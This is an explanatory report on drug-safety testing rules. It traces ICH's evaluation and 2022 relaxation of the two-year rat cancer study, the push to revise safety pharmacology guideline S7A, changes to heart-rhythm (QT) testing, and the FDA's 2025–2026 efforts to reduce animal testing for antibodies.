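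The 82% figure is less impressive than it looks, because more than 60% of long rat studies are negative anyway, according to *EMA commentary on the ICH guideline for testing for carcinogenicity of pharmaceuticals*, by van der Laan, Andersson and colleagues. Predicting "no tumours" for every drug would therefore have been right more often than not. The three signs clearly improved on that, but they still missed tumours in nearly one drug in five. The argument for ignoring those tumours came from companies that wanted to stop running the study.

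The European delegation rechecked the companies' data and found that the drugs' intended action explained most of the tumours. For example, a drug that stimulates a hormone receptor may cause tumours in the organs that respond to the hormone. The FDA examined another 44 drugs and the Japanese industry association 64, and both sets of results supported the earlier conclusions. Predictions might therefore be more accurate if they considered how a drug works as well as the three signs.

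All of this work used rat studies that had already finished. It couldn't show whether specialists would predict the results as well without knowing them, or whether regulators in different countries would interpret the same evidence the same way.

### An experiment without waivers

In November 2011, ICH formed a group to discuss the proposal, and ICH's six founding parties made the subject an official topic in February 2012, according to Ogawa, Nishimura and Nishikawa (2023), in *Outline of the ICH S1B (R1) Guideline*. The experiment began in August 2013, after a public consultation.

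A company that took part wrote an assessment of its drug's cancer risk while the rat study was still in preparation or under way. It predicted which tumours, if any, the rats would develop, and put the drug in one of four categories:

- Category 1: the drug is highly likely to cause cancer in people, so its label would carry a warning whatever happened in the rats.
- Category 2: the risk to people is uncertain, and a rat study would help.
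- Category 3a: the drug will probably cause tumours in rats, but through a mechanism known not to matter in people.
- Category 3b: the drug is highly unlikely to cause tumours in either.

The company sent the file to one regulator, whose staff removed the names of the company and the drug before sharing it. Reviewers at each regulator then chose a category independently. When the rat study finished, the regulators decided whether its result was positive, negative or unclear without seeing the earlier prediction, and then matched the two.

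Companies could at first submit an assessment up to 18 months after dosing began. From June 2016 ICH cut this to 14 months to reduce the chance that early results would influence the prediction. This was sensible, because companies wrote 60% of the assessments in months 13 to 18, as Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues (2024) report in *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study*. Regulators rejected one assessment because it contained interim results.

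No company could skip its rat study, however strong its case, because the experiment needed the results to check the predictions. Companies therefore did extra work and still paid for the study.

Participation was poor. *On Eliminating Two-Year Rat Carcinogenicity Studies for Pharma* (Brennan, 2016) reports that regulators had received 25 assessments by September 2015, about a third of the number of rat study plans the FDA received in the same period. ICH had expected about 50 in two years, and it extended the deadline by another two, to December 2017. The early results can't have encouraged companies either. Companies had put 16 of the first 25 drugs in category 3, and regulators accepted six of these, rejected seven and failed to agree on three.

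### From majority decisions to unanimous ones

At first only the three founding regulators took part, because they already had agreements to share confidential data. They settled on a single category for each drug even when one of them disagreed. Health Canada joined in 2015, which made a two-against-two split possible, so the regulators stopped issuing a joint verdict and reported their differences to the working group instead. When Switzerland became the fifth regulator in 2016, a tie on a yes-or-no question was no longer possible, but they continued to report their differences rather than issue a joint verdict.

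Without majority decisions, a drug on which regulators disagreed had no final category, so ICH had to decide what would count as agreement. To collect enough cases, it counted a drug as category 3 if at least one regulator accepted the company's argument. When writing the new rule, however, the working group concentrated on drugs that every regulator had placed in category 3, because future decisions were most likely to match in those cases.

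No single regulator was responsible for most of the disagreement. In all but one case where a regulator took a stricter view than the company, at least one other regulator did too, and the stricter regulators varied from drug to drug, so a company couldn't solve the problem by persuading one especially cautious agency.

### What the predictions got right and wrong

Twenty-five companies submitted 49 assessments. After the one exclusion, and three cases in which the company never supplied the rat results, 45 complete cases remained. Companies had placed 31 of these drugs in category 3. At least one regulator agreed for 24 of the 31, and all the regulators agreed for 12, or 27% of the 45 complete cases. For the seven category 3 drugs on which no regulator agreed, every regulator wanted the rat study.

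The table compares the regulators' categories with what happened in the rats. Its category 3 includes drugs that only some regulators placed there.

| Regulators' category | Drugs | No tumours from the drug | Unclear | Tumours from the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: likely to cause cancer in people | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2: uncertain | 18 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 3a: tumours expected in rats only | 12 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
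| 3b: no tumours expected | 12 | 9 | 2 | 1 |

Predictions that a drug was harmless were fairly accurate, but predictions of particular tumours were poor. Only four of the 12 drugs in category 3a clearly caused tumours, sometimes in organs that nobody had expected. One drug, for example, caused a leukaemia and a type of thyroid tumour that the company had not predicted. These appeared only when the rats had more than 60 times as much of the drug in their bodies as patients would, so regulators still considered the risk to people low. They reached the same conclusion about the other tumours in category 3a.

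In Case 122, the company and at least one regulator had expected no tumours, but the rats developed uterine cancer at doses not far above those for patients. In the six-month study, the uteruses of the treated rats had been much heavier than normal, but neither the company nor the regulators had recognised this as a warning. Bourcier and colleagues now advise treating heavier reproductive organs as a possible risk factor even if the tissue looks normal under the microscope.

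One serious miss among the 24 drugs in category 3 is a rate of about 4%, but with so few drugs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 21%. A miss means that regulators would have approved a drug without information they considered important. It doesn't mean that the drug would have caused cancer in patients, since a rat tumour may be a false alarm.

Regulators also found the result of the rat study itself unclear for eight of the 45 drugs, and companies had called seven of those results negative. *The ICHS1 Regulatory Testing Paradigm of Carcinogenicity in rats* (van der Laan, Bourcier and colleagues, 2019) describes one case in which female rats given an antiviral drug had significantly more of a certain thyroid tumour than untreated rats in the same study, but no more than untreated rats in earlier studies. Some regulators called the study positive because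 the increase had crossed a statistical threshold fixed in advance, while others considered the rest of the evidence and called it negative. They all thought the drug probably had not caused the extra tumours, but a positive result can still affect a drug's label, especially in the United States.

In other cases the rat study provided evidence that prediction could not. One company was developing the first drug of its kind, which stimulated the growth of blood vessels, a process that tumours also depend on. The company and regulators agreed that the cancer risk was uncertain. The drug caused no tumours in the rats, even at a dose high enough to produce its intended effect and well above the level in patients.

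### How far the 27% can be trusted

The companies chose which drugs to submit, and ICH had told them that it particularly wanted category 3. According to van der Laan and Andersson's commentary, the FDA received 145 compounds with cancer studies from 2013 to 2017, while the experiment had 48 usable assessments. On the extreme assumption that none of the drugs companies held back would have qualified, the true share would be closer to 8% than 27%, so the estimate depends heavily on drugs that nobody assessed.

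Other features of the experiment probably made the share too low. Many disagreements arose because the company had left something out or had not explained a finding in the six-month study. Regulators could ask only limited questions, and a company that had to run the rat study anyway had little reason to pay for extra experiments. Under a real waiver system, the company could answer the objections. If regulators had eventually accepted all 12 category 3 drugs on which they were split, the share would have been 53%.

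*The ICH S1 Regulatory Testing Paradigm of Carcinogenicity in rats* (van der Laan, Bourcier and colleagues, 2021) was the final report by the working group's regulators before the new rule. It supported an alternative to the rodent study for drugs like those in the unanimous cases, but concluded that the study was still worth running for a significant number of others.

### The 2022 addendum

ICH kept the text of S1B and attached an addendum, S1B(R1), which allows a company to replace the rat study with a weight-of-evidence assessment, a judgement based on several kinds of data taken together. The company considers six factors:

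- Target biology: whether the part of the body's chemistry that the drug acts on has any known connection with cancer, and whether similar drugs have caused tumours.
- Secondary pharmacology: whether the drug also acts on anything else that could promote cancer, such as a hormone receptor.
- Tissue changes in long toxicity studies, above all the six-month rat study.
- Hormonal effects, including changes in the weight of glands and reproductive organs.
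- Damage to genes or chromosomes.
- Effects on the immune system, which normally helps to suppress some cancers.

The assessment has no score or pass mark. If the evidence as a whole indicates that the drug is either likely or unlikely to cause cancer in people, the company can ask regulators to agree that a rat study would add nothing. If the risk remains uncertain, the company should normally run the study, but it can first try to settle a particular doubt with other experiments. For instance, it might measure hormone levels in patients to find out whether a change seen in rats also happens in people.

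New kinds of drug face a higher standard because no similar drug has been through a rat study. The experiment included 12 such drugs, and regulators unanimously accepted only two as category 3. The maker of one had tested a related drug, which it later abandoned, in rats for two years. The maker of the other showed that six months of dosing at 54 times the human exposure had caused no worrying changes.

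A company that skips the rat study usually still needs a mouse study, preferably the short one in engineered mice. European regulators, who had already tried to drop the long mouse study in the 1990s, objected to keeping it as an option. They argued that a mouse study was hard to justify if a rat study would add nothing, but the option remained. In practice, the FDA has waived the mouse study for some drugs it already considered likely to cause cancer in people, according to Lhasa Limited's *Insights from the experts*.

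The addendum also left the old study administratively easier to run than to skip. Only a company that wants to skip it has to write a detailed weight-of-evidence assessment and defend it before each regulator.

### Use since 2022

According to Ogawa and colleagues, the United States and Switzerland put the addendum into effect in August 2022, followed by Japan, the European Union and China in March 2023 and Canada in July. In November 2023, Brazil and South Korea were still working on it, and Saudi Arabia, Mexico and Turkey had not yet implemented it.

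Neither ICH nor the large regulators appear to have published the number of rat studies that companies have skipped. The partial figures suggest real but cautious use of the option to skip them. The EMA received more than 40 requests about the need for animal cancer studies in 2021 and 2022, while the addendum was still a draft or newly adopted. Some companies wanted to leave out the rat study, and others only to postpone it until after approval. The agency often allowed postponement. It was also open to leaving the study out, but turned down companies that had not supplied the whole assessment.

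By 2024 two or more agencies had reviewed the same assessment in 22 cases and reached the same conclusion in 20. Todd Bourcier, who represented the FDA in the working group, gave these figures at an event held by Lhasa, which sells software for preparing the assessments. If companies still bring the FDA about 29 drugs a year that need cancer testing, as they did from 2013 to 2017, the 22 cases would be perhaps a third of the drugs from two years. But agencies can also agree that a study is necessary, so the 20 agreements aren't a count of waivers, and agreement is easier between two agencies than among five.

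The FDA has set up an internal forum to keep its decisions consistent. Its early experience matched the experiment reasonably well, although the quality of companies' submissions varied, according to *ICH S1B(R1)*, a webinar summary from the American College of Toxicology. If 27% of those 29 drugs a year qualified, companies would avoid about eight rat studies and use 4,000 to 5,500 fewer rats each year.

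Timing discourages some companies from asking to skip the two-year study. The most important evidence comes from the six-month rat study, which they often run fairly late in development. If a regulator then refuses, running the two-year study may delay the application for approval. Favourable advice from the EMA doesn't bind it either, and it makes its decision when it reviews the full application. Vahle and colleagues asked regulators to answer within three or four months.

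### Was the rat study locked in?

A company that left out the rat study without regulators' agreement risked a delay of up to four years. One regulator's permission helped little while the others still wanted the data, so regulators had to act together for most companies to benefit. On these two points, the study fits the definition of lock-in well.

It is much harder to show that the rule outlasted a broad judgement against it. Many toxicologists doubted the study in 2011, and regulators took the companies' proposal seriously enough to test it. But when the regulators reviewed actual drugs, they unanimously rejected seven of the 31 category 3 claims and split on 12 more. If they could all have dropped the routine requirement together in 2013, without expense or disruption, they would probably have refused, because they didn't yet know which drugs could safely go without it. They had reasonable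 grounds for a narrower rule only once most of the results were in, around 2020, and ICH adopted the addendum about two years later, which is quick by its standards.

Most of the delay was needed to get the evidence, but some was avoidable. ICH spent two and a half years agreeing on the experiment and designing it, more than four years collecting predictions, and three years waiting for the last rat results. Finishing the text, consultation and adoption took the remaining 20 months. The wait for results was unavoidable because the test under review lasts two years, but the predictions could have been collected faster. At 29 drugs a year, the FDA's companies alone could have supplied 50 cases in less than two years if they had submitted a prediction for every drug.

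Regulators could have offered companies something in return, such as a lower fee or a faster review of another part of the application. The large agencies could also have used the hundreds of finished rat studies in their archives, giving reviewers the earlier data on each drug without the two-year result. This evidence would have been weaker, because some reviewers would have recognised the drugs and knowledge of many drug classes had grown since the original studies. It might still have been enough to justify early waivers for the safest group, such as antivirals that act on a target found only in the virus.

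Waiting did protect against a worse rule. If ICH had let companies decide for themselves in 2013, companies could have skipped at least 31 of the 45 studies, including the one that found uterine cancer and several that every regulator wanted. ICH had accepted the test in engineered mice before examining its accuracy, and critics were still attacking that decision 15 years later. The addendum isn't open to quite the same complaint, because ICH gathered evidence before adopting it.

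Some rat studies still go ahead because regulators don't all agree to waive them. Regulators were split on 17 of the 45 drugs, usually because some were satisfied without the study and others wanted it. A company wanting to sell such a drug in all five markets would still have to run the study. Every regulator would have waived it for only 13 drugs: the 12 in category 3 and one that they all considered likely to cause cancer in people. The cautious regulators may well have been right in some of the 17 split cases.

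## Safety pharmacology and heart-rhythm tests

ICH took more than a decade to relax the rule on the two-year rat study, largely because it had to produce the evidence first. In safety pharmacology, which covers drugs' effects on vital functions, ICH has left its general guideline, S7A, unchanged since 2000. Over roughly the same period, it has changed the rules for testing heart rhythm several times by publishing questions and answers.

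### The core battery

Toxicity studies mainly look for damage to organs, but a drug can also kill by disturbing how an organ works, for example by slowing breathing, while leaving the tissue looking normal. ICH set out how to test for such effects in *Safety Pharmacology Studies for Human Pharmaceuticals* (2000), known as S7A. Companies had run these tests long before ICH existed, but the FDA's edition of S7A notes that there was no internationally accepted definition of the studies or advice on how to design them. Two earlier guidelines, M3 and S6, had told companies to run safety pharmacology studies but left the details for later.

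The guideline sets a core battery of tests on three systems:

- Heart and circulation: laboratories typically record blood pressure, heart rate and the heart's electrical activity in conscious dogs or monkeys.
- Nervous system: observers score the behaviour, movement and reflexes of rats or mice.
- Breathing: a rat typically receives one dose and sits in a chamber that measures its breaths.

Companies add studies of the kidneys or gut if earlier results give them a reason to worry.

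S7A lasted partly because it leaves the choice of method open. For breathing, a company has to record the rate and another measure, such as the volume of each breath, but can choose its own equipment. Laboratories could therefore improve their methods without a new guideline. *25 years of applying the 3Rs principles in safety pharmacology* (2026) describes a jacket that records breathing, heartbeat and activity in rats that move freely and live in groups. Researchers have used it to run the breathing and nervous system tests on the same animals. S7A also permits non-animal methods where feasible, though companies still almost always test in both a rodent and a non-rodent.

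The breathing test is the weakest of the three. A recent analysis of several companies' data found that it predicted patients' breathing problems poorly, according to *25 years of applying the 3Rs principles in safety pharmacology*. Researchers have built possible replacements from human lung cells, including lungs-on-a-chip. But they rarely if ever report how many harmful drugs these tests catch or how many safe ones they wrongly flag, so regulators have little basis for trusting the replacements.

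### The campaign to revise S7A

Two industry scientists, Jean-Pierre Valentin and Derek Leishman, published calls for a revision in 2023 and 2025. Companies in the three founding industry associations then answered a survey on which parts of the guideline ICH should revisit. *Results from an EFPIA, JPMA, PhRMA industry survey*, by Valentin, Chiba and colleagues, reports 65 responses.

| Part of S7A | Share in favour of revisiting it |
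|---|---|
| Treating different types of drug alike | 89% |
| Laboratory tests for effects on unintended targets | 85% |
| What counts as an adverse effect | 77% |
| How to combine the evidence on risk | 75% |
| Taking these measurements during general toxicity studies | 72% |
| The core battery | 58% to 68% |
| When to run the studies | Under 50% |
| How to validate new methods | Under 50% |

Most respondents considered the core battery valuable, so these figures don't show opposition to the tests. "Revisiting" could mean a full revision or only a set of questions and answers. Support was low for changing the rules on validating new methods, which matter most to anyone hoping to replace animal tests. All the respondents came from industry, and the lowest figure for the core battery, 58%, represents about 38 responses.

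Regulators joined the discussion at a three-day workshop in Brussels in February 2026. The Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI), which brings together scientists from companies and agencies, hosted it with two groups that promote alternatives to animal testing. HESI's *Workshop on the Revision of ICH S7A* reports unanimous agreement that S7A needs revising, with a shift from mandatory tests to weight of evidence. Valentin (2026), in *Revisiting ICH S7A after 25 years*, sets out the resulting priorities.

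This agreement counts for more than the survey, but the participants did not settle the hardest questions, which were what a weight-of-evidence assessment would contain and which changes in an animal are adverse. Until they do, nobody can tell which tests a company could leave out. The participants also could not commit their agencies to a revision.

The FDA held another workshop with HESI and the Safety Pharmacology Society on 28 July 2026. It focused on new approach methodologies (NAMs), laboratory or computer methods meant to replace or reduce animal tests. In its announcement, the FDA (2026) proposed to define specific uses for NAMs in each area of safety pharmacology and build consensus for reopening S7A. The agency called the revision "forthcoming" but said the workshop itself would not change any ICH guideline.

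ICH does not appear to have accepted the topic by early December 2026. It adopted four new topics in May 2025, according to Swissmedic, but S7A was not one of them. RAPS's *ICH announces new topics* reported that the new guidelines ICH announced that November concern real-world evidence and biosimilars. Swissmedic's account of the June 2026 Assembly does not mention S7A either, and the FDA was still seeking agreement to reopen it a month later. The campaign has some high-level support. In October 2026 a coalition of the world's drug regulators, ICMRA (2026), described revisions of existing ICH guidelines as an opportunity to set clearer expectations for non-animal methods, though it did not single out S7A.

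The February workshop took place about two months after ICH's usual December deadline for proposals. If a member proposes the topic in December 2026, the Assembly could accept it in spring 2027, and a new text would follow between 2031 and 2033 if it took the usual four to six years. ICH's planned changes to topic selection could alter that timetable.

It is too early to call S7A locked in. The text is 26 years old, but the first clear sign of agreement between regulators and companies dates from February 2026. The best argument that delay has already caused problems is that S7A treats different drugs the same way. EMA's *ICH S7A Safety pharmacology studies for human pharmaceuticals* confirms that the guideline covers both chemical drugs and biotechnology products, which can carry very different risks. For example, antibodies are unlikely to act directly on the channels that control the heartbeat.

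### The QT interval and the human study

At each heartbeat, an electrical signal makes the heart's main chambers contract, and their cells then reset for the next beat. The QT interval, measured on an electrocardiogram (ECG), is the time from the start of that signal to the end of the reset. It lasts about 0.4 seconds at rest and gets shorter when the heart beats faster, so researchers correct it for heart rate and call the result QTc. A drug that lengthens QTc can set off torsades de pointes, a fast, irregular rhythm that is sometimes fatal.

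Several drugs, including the allergy medicine terfenadine, left the market because of this rhythm. All the drugs withdrawn for this reason slowed the reset, mainly by blocking a potassium channel called hERG, according to *QT Assessment in Early Drug Development*. ICH responded in May 2005 with two guidelines. Under S7B, companies test whether a drug blocks hERG in cells and whether it lengthens the QT interval in animals. Under E14, they measure the effect on the QT interval in people. For most new drugs that reach the bloodstream, this meant a dedicated "thorough QT study".

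Ji, Johannesen and Garnett (2025) describe the study's design in *FDA's insights*. Healthy volunteers take the drug at a dose high enough to produce the highest concentration patients might reach, for example because of kidney disease. For comparison, volunteers also take a placebo and moxifloxacin, an antibiotic that lengthens QTc slightly. If the study fails to detect moxifloxacin's effect, it could have missed the new drug's effect too.

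A drug passes if the study rules out an average increase of 10 milliseconds. This means the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the increase must be below 10, after the volunteers' starting values and the placebo effect are subtracted. An increase of that size is harmless in a healthy person, but it could grow in a patient with more of the drug in the blood and a weak heart. A company whose drug fails usually has to monitor ECGs more closely in later trials.

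The original design was expensive because it required several treatment groups and many volunteers. Companies analysed each time point after the dose separately and had to rule out a 10-millisecond increase at every one. Chance variation at a single time point could make a harmless drug fail, so companies needed large groups to reduce that variation.

The laboratory and animal tests also gave many false alarms. *QT Assessment in Early Drug Development* reports that Park and colleagues compared the tests' results for 150 drugs with human studies of the same drugs and found a high rate of false positives. Even a true effect on QTc is only a warning, since some drugs lengthen the interval without causing the dangerous rhythm. Ji and colleagues at the FDA report that scientists worry companies have dropped promising drugs or chosen worse ones to avoid a QT signal. The number of safe drugs lost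 this way is hard to estimate, because a company that drops a drug early never finds out whether it would have been safe.

The rules did seem to protect patients. Ji and colleagues write that no drug has left the US market because of torsades since the FDA adopted the guidelines, but the review they cite is from 2013 and can't cover later years. Regulators therefore wanted a cheaper and more accurate way to get the same protection.

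### Modelling concentration instead of time

ICH published the first questions and answers on E14 in 2008 and has revised them several times. The most important change was a new way to analyse the data. Instead of looking at each time point separately, researchers fit a line to all the measurements:

change in QTc = a + b × (concentration of the drug in the blood)

Suppose that each extra 100 nanograms per millilitre adds 1 millisecond, that a is zero, and that concentrations in patients could reach 500 nanograms per millilitre. The predicted effect is then 5 milliseconds. If the upper confidence limit at that concentration is 8 milliseconds, the drug passes. Every measurement helps estimate the line, so the company needs fewer volunteers.

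In December 2015 ICH accepted concentration-response analysis as the main analysis. It also let companies apply this analysis to the first trials in people, where volunteers already take rising doses, instead of running a dedicated study. The company still needs a placebo group and good ECGs. It can omit moxifloxacin, the comparison drug, only if the trial reaches concentrations at least twice the highest that patients are likely to reach, because any real effect should be easier to see at that exposure.

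Ji and colleagues reviewed 424 QT reports that the FDA had assessed between 2016 and mid-2024. Dedicated studies that used the new analysis had median sample sizes 35% to 67% smaller, depending on the design. The share of reports based on dedicated studies fell from 75% in 2016 to 41% in 2023, while the share based on early trials rose from 6% to 39%. However, the FDA received more reports over the period, and the number of dedicated studies stayed fairly stable. Early trials therefore seem to have accounted for much of the growth without replacing dedicated studies.

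In 72% of the 134 dedicated studies run in 2016 or later, the company had not asked to use the alternative. It had asked in the other 38, and the FDA refused 36 times, mostly because the drug concentrations in the early trials were too low. In the remaining two cases, the FDA agreed but the company ran the dedicated study anyway. These 38 cases overstate how often the FDA refuses, because companies whose requests succeeded are mostly among the roughly 110 reports based on early trials.

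The model can also give misleading predictions. Macimorelin, a drug for diagnosing growth hormone deficiency, lengthened QTc some time after its concentration peaked. A model that allowed for this delay, fitted to the single high dose in the dedicated study, would have predicted a smaller effect at lower doses. But in an earlier trial of two lower doses, QTc followed the same course over time at both. The FDA's reviewer found the problem only by checking that trial.

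### CiPA and the 2022 answers

A separate project tackled the false alarms. The Comprehensive in vitro Proarrhythmia Assay (CiPA), which began in 2013, started from the fact that hERG is only one of several channels that control the heartbeat. If a drug blocks hERG but also reduces certain sodium or calcium currents, the effects can partly cancel out. CiPA therefore combines three methods:

- Tests of the drug on several human heart channels in the laboratory.
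- A computer model that uses the results to predict the effect on a heart cell.
- Tests on heart cells grown from human stem cells, to catch anything the model missed.

ECGs from the first human trials then provide a further check. A parallel Japanese project tested the stem-cell method on 60 substances in several laboratories. According to *25 years of applying the 3Rs principles in safety pharmacology*, the results agreed well with a public database of drugs' known risks, and even better when researchers counted only the drug not bound to proteins.

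ICH published new questions and answers covering both S7B and E14 in 2022. They include CiPA's three methods, but only as optional follow-up tests. There are no public figures on how often regulators accept these methods, and no published case in which their results determined whether a drug was approved.

The larger practical change relied on the two tests already in S7B. If a drug has little effect on hERG and does not lengthen QTc in a well-run animal study, the company can use this "double-negative" result to support its human data, and no longer has to give volunteers enough of the drug to reach twice the highest likely concentration. *Update on ICH E14/S7B Cardiac Safety Regulations* adds that S7B had lacked detail on how to run these tests, which the new answers supplied.

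For example, the human QT study of nirmatrelvir, one of the two ingredients in Pfizer's Covid-19 treatment Paxlovid, had only ten volunteers. Their blood levels of the drug reached 1.5 times the highest expected in patients, and the earlier rule would have required moxifloxacin in a study with levels that low. But in the laboratory, blocking half the hERG channels was estimated to take at least 173 times the level in patients, and monkeys showed no QTc change at twice the level in patients. The FDA accepted the combined evidence in place of a dedicated study.

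FDA reviewers considered such evidence for 51 drug submissions from 2020 to 2024. In 48 of them, it supported using early trials instead of a dedicated study. The other three involved drugs that companies can't easily test against a placebo or at high doses, which are often cancer drugs. No drug has yet succeeded by this route.

### Why the QT rules changed sooner

The procedure was not much lighter. ICH put the 2022 answers out for consultation in 2020, and EFPIA's *Submission of comments on ICH guideline E14/S7B* (2020) broadly supported them. The individual steps were not especially fast either. Concentration modelling became the main analysis ten years after E14, and CiPA's methods entered the guidance nine years after the project began. Companies gained because they could use the first improvement while regulators and scientists were still working on the next.

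The evidence was also easier to get. Human QT studies already recorded drug concentrations along with ECGs, so FDA staff could apply both analyses to finished studies. In 2006 the agency had set up a single team to review most QT data, which let it see the pattern across many drugs. Researchers tested the new approach in a small trial of five drugs known to lengthen QTc, and the trial took far less time than a two-year rat study.

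ICH also kept the 10-millisecond limit, so no regulator had to accept a higher risk. Its members had to agree only that the new analysis could reliably show whether a drug stayed within that limit. Companies could still run the dedicated study if they preferred it.

This gradual approach left much of the 2005 system in place. The original text of S7B still applies, QTc is still the main warning sign, and using CiPA's better account of which drugs are dangerous is still optional. The 2022 answers also gave companies a new reason to run a good animal study, because it can spare them a larger human study.

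ICH could also use questions and answers to clarify parts of S7A, such as what counts as an adverse effect, or when a company can take the core measurements during a general toxicity study. Replacing the breathing test would take more than this, because there is no comparable set of human results to check the new lung models against. Companies could start building one now by running the models alongside the rat test and comparing both with the results of their clinical trials.

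## The US move away from animal tests in 2025 and 2026

ICH relaxed its heart-rhythm rules with its members' agreement, but in 2025 the FDA set out on its own to reduce animal testing, starting with monoclonal antibodies. The FDA helped found ICH and oversees the world's largest drug market, so if any single member can leave a common standard, it should be the FDA.

### The 2022 law and the 2025 roadmap

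Congress passed the FDA Modernization Act 2.0 in December 2022. The act replaced the older drug law's mention of animal tests with "nonclinical tests", a category that includes cell-based methods and computer models as well as animal studies. According to Eglovitch's *FDA drafts guidance on animal testing alternatives* (2026), the act confirmed that companies can use non-animal methods to support a first human trial or a biosimilar application. It did not ban animal studies or require the FDA to accept any particular replacement, and it did not change ICH's guidelines. In July 2026 the House of Representatives passed a follow-up bill, the FDA Modernization Act 3.0, as reported in *Advancing NAMs in China, Qualifying NAMs* (2026), a newsletter from Pro Anima, a French group that promotes non-animal research.

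The FDA published its roadmap on 10 April 2025, with the long-term aim of making animal studies the exception in safety testing. The agency would begin with antibodies and move on to other biological products and chemical drugs. Companies could submit results from new approach methodologies (NAMs) alongside their animal data. They could also use safety data from patients in countries with comparable regulators (Craven, 2026, *Experts say FDA's plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success*). The FDA also planned to launch a pilot within a year, in which selected antibody developers would rely mainly on non-animal tests.

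Antibodies were a sensible place to start. They are large proteins that mostly stay out of the tissues and bind to a specific target, so the harm they do usually comes from too much of the intended effect. The body breaks them down like other proteins, whereas the liver can turn a chemical drug into new substances that differ between species. Most antibodies also work only in monkeys and people, so testing them in animals usually requires monkeys, which is expensive and contentious.

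### The antibody draft and ICH's S6(R1)

The FDA released its draft guidance *Monoclonal Antibodies* (2025) on 2 December 2025. It covers antibodies with a single target, for any disease except cancer, but excludes antibodies that carry another drug and products built from antibody fragments. A separate FDA draft from May 2026, *Oncology Pharmaceuticals* (2026), covers biological and conjugated drugs for cancer.

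The ICH guideline on the same subject is S6(R1), which ICH's *Preclinical safety evaluation of biotechnology-derived pharmaceuticals* (2024) reproduces. The two texts compare as follows.

| | ICH S6(R1) | FDA draft |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Drugs made by biotechnology | Single-target antibodies, except for cancer |
| Longest study for a drug that patients take long term | Six months | Usually three months in monkeys or other non-rodents, plus a weight-of-evidence assessment |
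| Drug works in both a rodent and a non-rodent | Normally both species in the early studies, then usually one | Rodents alone may be enough throughout |
| Drug works in no test species | Consider engineered animals or a matching animal protein | No toxicity studies |
| Status | Final since 2011 | Draft |

The weight-of-evidence assessment is meant to supply what the missing three months might have shown. For example, a company with an antibody that blocks a protein involved in inflammation would dose monkeys for three months, then gather existing research on the protein, the side effects of earlier antibodies against it, and the results of its own first trials in people. If people born without the protein catch more infections, the company already knows to watch for infections in patients, and another three months of monkey data would probably add little.

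NAMs come last on the FDA's list of evidence for this assessment, and they are optional. The draft therefore reduces animal use mainly by shortening the monkey study and using existing knowledge. It does not depend on organ-on-a-chip devices or other new technology working as well as animal tests.

Even a three-month study is unnecessary if the monkeys' immune systems clear the antibody from their blood, because a longer study would then test very little of the drug. It is also unnecessary if a short study caused anaemia so severe that the animals would probably die in a longer one. If earlier antibodies against the same target have shown that animals do not predict the effects in people, the FDA would not require any toxicity studies.

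The row on species departs more clearly from ICH than the shorter study does, although it has attracted less attention. Prior and colleagues note that S6(R1) normally calls for both species in the early studies. The FDA would instead accept rodents alone from the beginning. This affects few products, because most antibodies do not work in rodents.

The FDA can plausibly argue that, on study length, it is only using freedom that S6 already gives. The original S6 text describes six months as generally appropriate for long-term drugs and adds that shorter studies have supported some approvals. The FDA says that its guidance "supplements" S6(R1), and its press release points to the flexibility in the ICH text. But the draft changes the default by reserving six-month studies for "exceptional cases", whereas under the usual reading of S6 a company has to justify stopping at three months.

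The draft does not define those cases. Companies and regulators have disagreed for years about what S6(R1) means by "similar" toxic effects, and an undefined exception could lead to the same kind of dispute. Craven reports that PhRMA, the American industry association, asked the FDA to explain how it would judge a weight-of-evidence assessment and where in an application the assessment belongs. PhRMA also wanted the guidance to cover antibodies with more than one target, because the body handles them in much the same way as single-target antibodies. That is reasonable where both targets are well understood, but blocking two at once can have effects that blocking either alone does not.

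### The 2026 draft on new methods

On 18 March 2026 the FDA published a second draft, on how companies can show that a NAM is good enough to use. Eglovitch lists the draft's four principles: context of use, human biological relevance, technical characterisation and fitness for purpose.

A company with a liver-on-a-chip, a small device that keeps human liver cells alive in flowing fluid, would have to meet all four. It would first state the chip's exact purpose, such as choosing which of two related drugs is less likely to injure the liver. It would then explain why damage to the cells in the chip is evidence about damage in patients. Next, it would show that the chip gives the same result when the laboratory repeats the test. Finally, it would show that the result helps the FDA make a decision, for example by filling a gap that animal studies leave.

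In its April 2026 progress report, the FDA overstates this draft's effect by describing it as making human-based methods the regulatory default. The draft usefully tells companies what evidence they need, but they still have to provide it, and the draft advises them to contact the relevant review division if they are unsure whether a method is suitable. By contrast, a company that runs the standard animal study doesn't have to prove first that the study predicts harm in people.

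### What the FDA has achieved and what companies have changed

The progress report marks every goal in the roadmap as achieved or exceeded. For the six-month monkey study, it says new policies have "eliminated" unnecessary studies, but the relevant policy was still a draft, marked "Not for Implementation" at the top of its pages.

The report also lists these achievements, not all of which reduce the use of animals:

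- The FDA made permanent its programme for approving new testing tools, which had more than 16 active submissions in early 2026. A liver chip had reached the final stages.
- The first artificial intelligence tool that the FDA qualified for drug development, AIM-NASH, helps pathologists score liver biopsies from patients in clinical trials. It does not replace an animal test.
- The report credits weight-of-evidence assessments with replacing cancer studies, an option that ICH introduced in 2022.
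- The report expects to save more than a million horseshoe crabs a year, because laboratories can now use a synthetic substitute for a reagent made from their blood. A million is roughly the whole annual harvest, so the figure assumes that practically every manufacturer will switch. Most of the crabs survive the bleeding anyway.

The report does not mention the antibody pilot that the FDA had planned to launch by then.

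The most practical change so far is a public database, available since late 2025, where companies can look up when the FDA accepts fewer species, smaller studies or alternative methods. This helps small companies most, because they have little experience with the agency and would otherwise have to guess what its reviewers will allow.

The report forecasts that the antibody guidance will save hundreds of monkeys a year. This is a modest number. The FDA puts a typical programme at 144 monkeys, so 500 monkeys would be fewer than four complete programmes. Shortening a study doesn't by itself reduce the number of animals, because group size depends little on the study's length. A company saves monkeys when it leaves out a whole study, for instance by running one three-month study instead of a one-month study followed by a six-month one.

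The FDA has published no count of antibody programmes that have done this. It is still planning a system to track animal use, so it can't yet say how much use has fallen. The Humane World Action Fund, an animal protection group, had asked the agency to set a target for reducing the use of monkeys. Craven's later article describes a favourable review by Yiting Lei and colleagues of the roadmap's first year, but the successes it lists come from the FDA's own report.

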